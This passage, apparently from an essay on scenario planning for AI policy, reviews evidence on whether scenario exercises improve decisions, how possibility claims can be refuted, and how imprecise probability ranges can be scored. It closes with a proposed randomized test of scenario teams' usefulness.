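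Wright and Goodwin consider it impossible to prepare for every scenario. When one of them ran exercises for a British defence company, participants sometimes proposed meteor strikes or invasions by extraterrestrials. They recommend strategies that an organisation can scale up or down, that diversify its activities, or that let it insure against the worst losses. They also suggest listing surprises that the scenarios leave out, then filtering the list by "perceived likelihood and impact". So even a method designed for low predictability needs rough judgements of probability to keep the list manageable.

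### Evidence on the quality of decisions

*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a scenario called "Brave New World" convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The scenario described a deregulated, globalised market very different from that of 2001. Nobody knows what the managers would have done without it. The article calls the empirical evidence that scenario planning affects executives' judgement "almost nonexistent".

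Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. Two of them measured confidence. The third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described differently, for example as a gain instead of an avoided loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have followed an elaborate procedure may feel that they decided well even if they didn't.

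*Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. The game shows that scenarios can help people abandon a failing plan, but not whether they help people recognise one, because switching was always right. A second version, in which players did best by keeping their strategy, would test that.

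The third workshop in the transport research comes closer to real decisions. At a federal agency, 27 experts recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings, before and after working with several scenarios. Their four options ranged from building specific projects, which was the least flexible, to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure.

| Option | Before | After |
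|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Advocates of scenarios would hope for this shift towards flexibility, but the study had no control group. The experts could also see in the questionnaire how flexible each option was, so they may have guessed which answer a scenario workshop was meant to encourage. Phadnis and colleagues tested the changes as though all 351 recommendations were independent, although each expert had supplied 13 of them, so the evidence is weaker than their p-values suggest. Flexibility also isn't always better, since an agency that keeps its money in reserve may leave a dangerous bridge unrepaired.

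None of these experiments tracked the outcome of a real decision. In an earlier field study, companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may simply be more likely to use it. Phadnis and his co-authors, who cite that study, think outcomes can't be used to judge the method because too many other factors influence them. They are right about a single decision, but if researchers randomly assigned many similar decisions to teams with and without scenarios, the other factors would tend to average out.

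Wright and Goodwin analyze scenario planning but report no new experiment. They list eight requirements for planning under low predictability and find that scenario planning, done correctly, meets four of them. One of the four is raising possibilities people would prefer to ignore. Scenario planning can fail to challenge people's assumptions, and can leave them overconfident in a narrow range of futures.

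An organisation may not use what a scenario teaches its participants. According to Popper, the armed services in the Pentagon negotiate a set of planning scenarios at great expense, and afterwards nobody wants to reopen it, partly because a new scenario might threaten some service's programmes. Uncertainties that the set left out then receive no further attention.

### What could refute "this could happen"

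If a scenario doesn't happen, that doesn't disprove the claim that it could have, but the claim can still conflict with existing knowledge. Suppose that in the leak storyline, forty small firms each run the stolen model on 50,000 advanced chips by 2030, for a total of two million chips. If production and export figures showed that such firms could obtain at most one million between them, the story would be impossible as written, and a critic could point this out years before 2030.

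The philosopher Gregor Betz, who developed an account of possibilistic prediction with climate science in mind, distinguishes possibilities that someone has shown to be consistent with existing knowledge from those that nobody has yet refuted. A planner who accepts only the first kind will miss dangers that no one has had time to study, but one who accepts both will have difficulty excluding far-fetched possibilities, such as the arrival of extraterrestrials. Scenario writers could at least label each claim about AI as demonstrated or merely unrefuted. If thieves have already stolen a comparable model, a leak is a demonstrated possibility, whereas a way of training leading models on a tenth of today's chips may only be unrefuted.

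Events can refute a claim that something can't happen, but not a claim that it could, and Wright and Goodwin propose a procedure that produces refutable claims. Participants estimate the best and worst results their organisation could achieve, then make them more extreme step by step until they no longer find them plausible, and write down why. In one example, a London taxi firm considers how fast competing underground trains might become. A 30-minute journey can't plausibly fall below 20 minutes within a few years, assuming no investment in new technology, but bag searches after a terrorist attack could make it much longer. If the journey time drops to 15 minutes, the firm's lower limit was wrong, and its written reason shows which assumption to check. Events can also refute the highest rating on Shackle's scale of surprise, but that rating comes without a reason.

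### Probabilities given as ranges

A forecaster who finds "it could happen" too vague and "30%" too precise can give a range, such as "between 20% and 40%", which is called an imprecise probability. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give the example of an urn of ten balls, of which three are red and the other seven could be any colour. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 30%, but nothing more is known. They discuss the philosopher Jim Joyce's view that such evidence justifies a range but no single number.

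A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. If the ministry gives its worst scenario a probability between 5% and 40%, the reserve has the lowest expected cost across the whole range. If the range is 1% to 40%, the small inspectorate has a lower expected cost than the reserve at the low end, so the ministry needs another rule to choose between them, such as planning for the worst case.

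A range of probabilities for a single event is harder to score than a range for a quantity. An 80% range for the number of developers can be checked against the true number, but whether an event happens doesn't show whether its probability was within a given range. Applying the Brier score to the midpoint would always give "20% to 40%" and "10% to 50%" the same score. Adding a penalty for width would give the forecaster a better score for answering exactly 30%, while adding a reward for width would lead her to exaggerate her uncertainty.

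Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no refinement of this kind can succeed. As Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, summarises the result, no scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities can have all three of these properties:

- It is real-valued, so each forecast gets a single number once the outcome is known.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change to the range changes the score only slightly.
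- It is strictly proper, so a forecaster does best by reporting her true range and worse by reporting any other.

The proof also assumes that the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and that a forecaster has no reason to reject another forecast that scores at least as well as hers in every outcome.

Ranges are difficult to score because each has two ends and a score is a single number. If two different ranges get the same score when the event happens, one of them must score at least as well as the other when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the other range can then report this one without scoring worse in either case. To prevent this, every range would need its own score for the case where the event happens. But the two ends can vary separately, so the possible ranges form a surface, and a continuous rule can't map a surface onto a line of scores without giving some different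 ranges the same score.

Ranges are still meaningful despite this, but a scorer has to drop some requirement on the scoring rule. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop strictness, so that a forecaster may consider some other ranges as good as her own. She would then lose nothing by reporting her own range, but the score would give her no reason to choose it over those others.

Another approach is to ask which single probabilities the forecaster would be willing to submit under an ordinary proper score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that the answer depends on her decision rule. If she accepts every number that is best according to at least one probability in her range, her answers reproduce the range. If she minimizes her worst-case expected Brier score, she submits only one number, such as 40% for a range of 20%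 to 40%, or 50% for 30% to 70%.

In Singh, Chau and Muandet's *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), the person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster which rules might be used to resolve the ambiguity and how likely each one is. The score depends on which rule is drawn. In a simplified version, the ministry tosses a coin to decide whether to score the lower or the upper end. A forecaster who judges each case by the corresponding end of her own range should report both ends honestly. But if she averages over the coin toss, she will prefer to report exactly 30% instead of 20% to 40%, because that lowers her average Brier score from 0.50 to 0.49 if the event happens and from 0.10 to 0.09 if it doesn't.

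Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, go further and hold that a range can be evaluated only relative to a decision and a model of how the data arise. They score a range by the loss to a cautious user who acts on it. In the ministry's table, every policy has its largest loss in the last scenario, so a cautious minister looks only at the highest probability in that scenario's range. The ranges 5% to 40% and 20% to 40% would lead her to the same policy and get the same score. Fröhlich and Williamson also find that the range with the best score need not be calibrated.

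For an AI scenario, the simplest solution is to ask the author for both a single probability and a range, and score only the single probability. The range can still inform decisions, and a scorer can check it roughly over many questions. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a "20% to 40%" chance and 60 of them happen, the ranges were wrong. The scorer should also report the width of the ranges, because "0% to 100%" would always pass this check.

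### Tests of usefulness that an exercise can fail

Critics can object that no scenario could fail a test of usefulness, because participants can always say that it broadened their thinking. This objection applies fairly to most reports of successful exercises, but organisers can avoid it by fixing the tests beforehand. The ministry might randomly choose ten of its twenty regional teams to spend a day on scenarios, while the other ten do an ordinary review of risks. All twenty teams would write plans before and after that day.

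| Claimed benefit | Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Better plans | Reviewers who don't know which teams used scenarios compare the old and new plans | The scenario teams' plans improve no more than the others' |
| Gaps found | An outside panel confirms each gap, such as a missing legal power or a job that nobody has | The other teams find as many |
| Surprises covered | After two years, outsiders list the AI events that required a response, and check which plans had provided for them | The other teams' plans covered as many |

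Counting changed plans would not be enough, since the transport experts might have changed many of their judgements just by answering the questions twice. A scenario team's survival isn't good evidence of its usefulness either. Popper observes that foresight offices survive if they make other departments want more of their work, so survival shows that the work is popular and perhaps that it is useful.

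The teams also need equal budgets for their preparations. Otherwise, a team could cover every surprise by planning for everything, just as a scenario set can achieve coverage by spanning an enormous range. With a fixed budget, money spent preparing for an event that never happens is unavailable for other plans. The scenario teams can then pass the third test only by choosing better than the other teams what to prepare for. Their stories don't have to come true.
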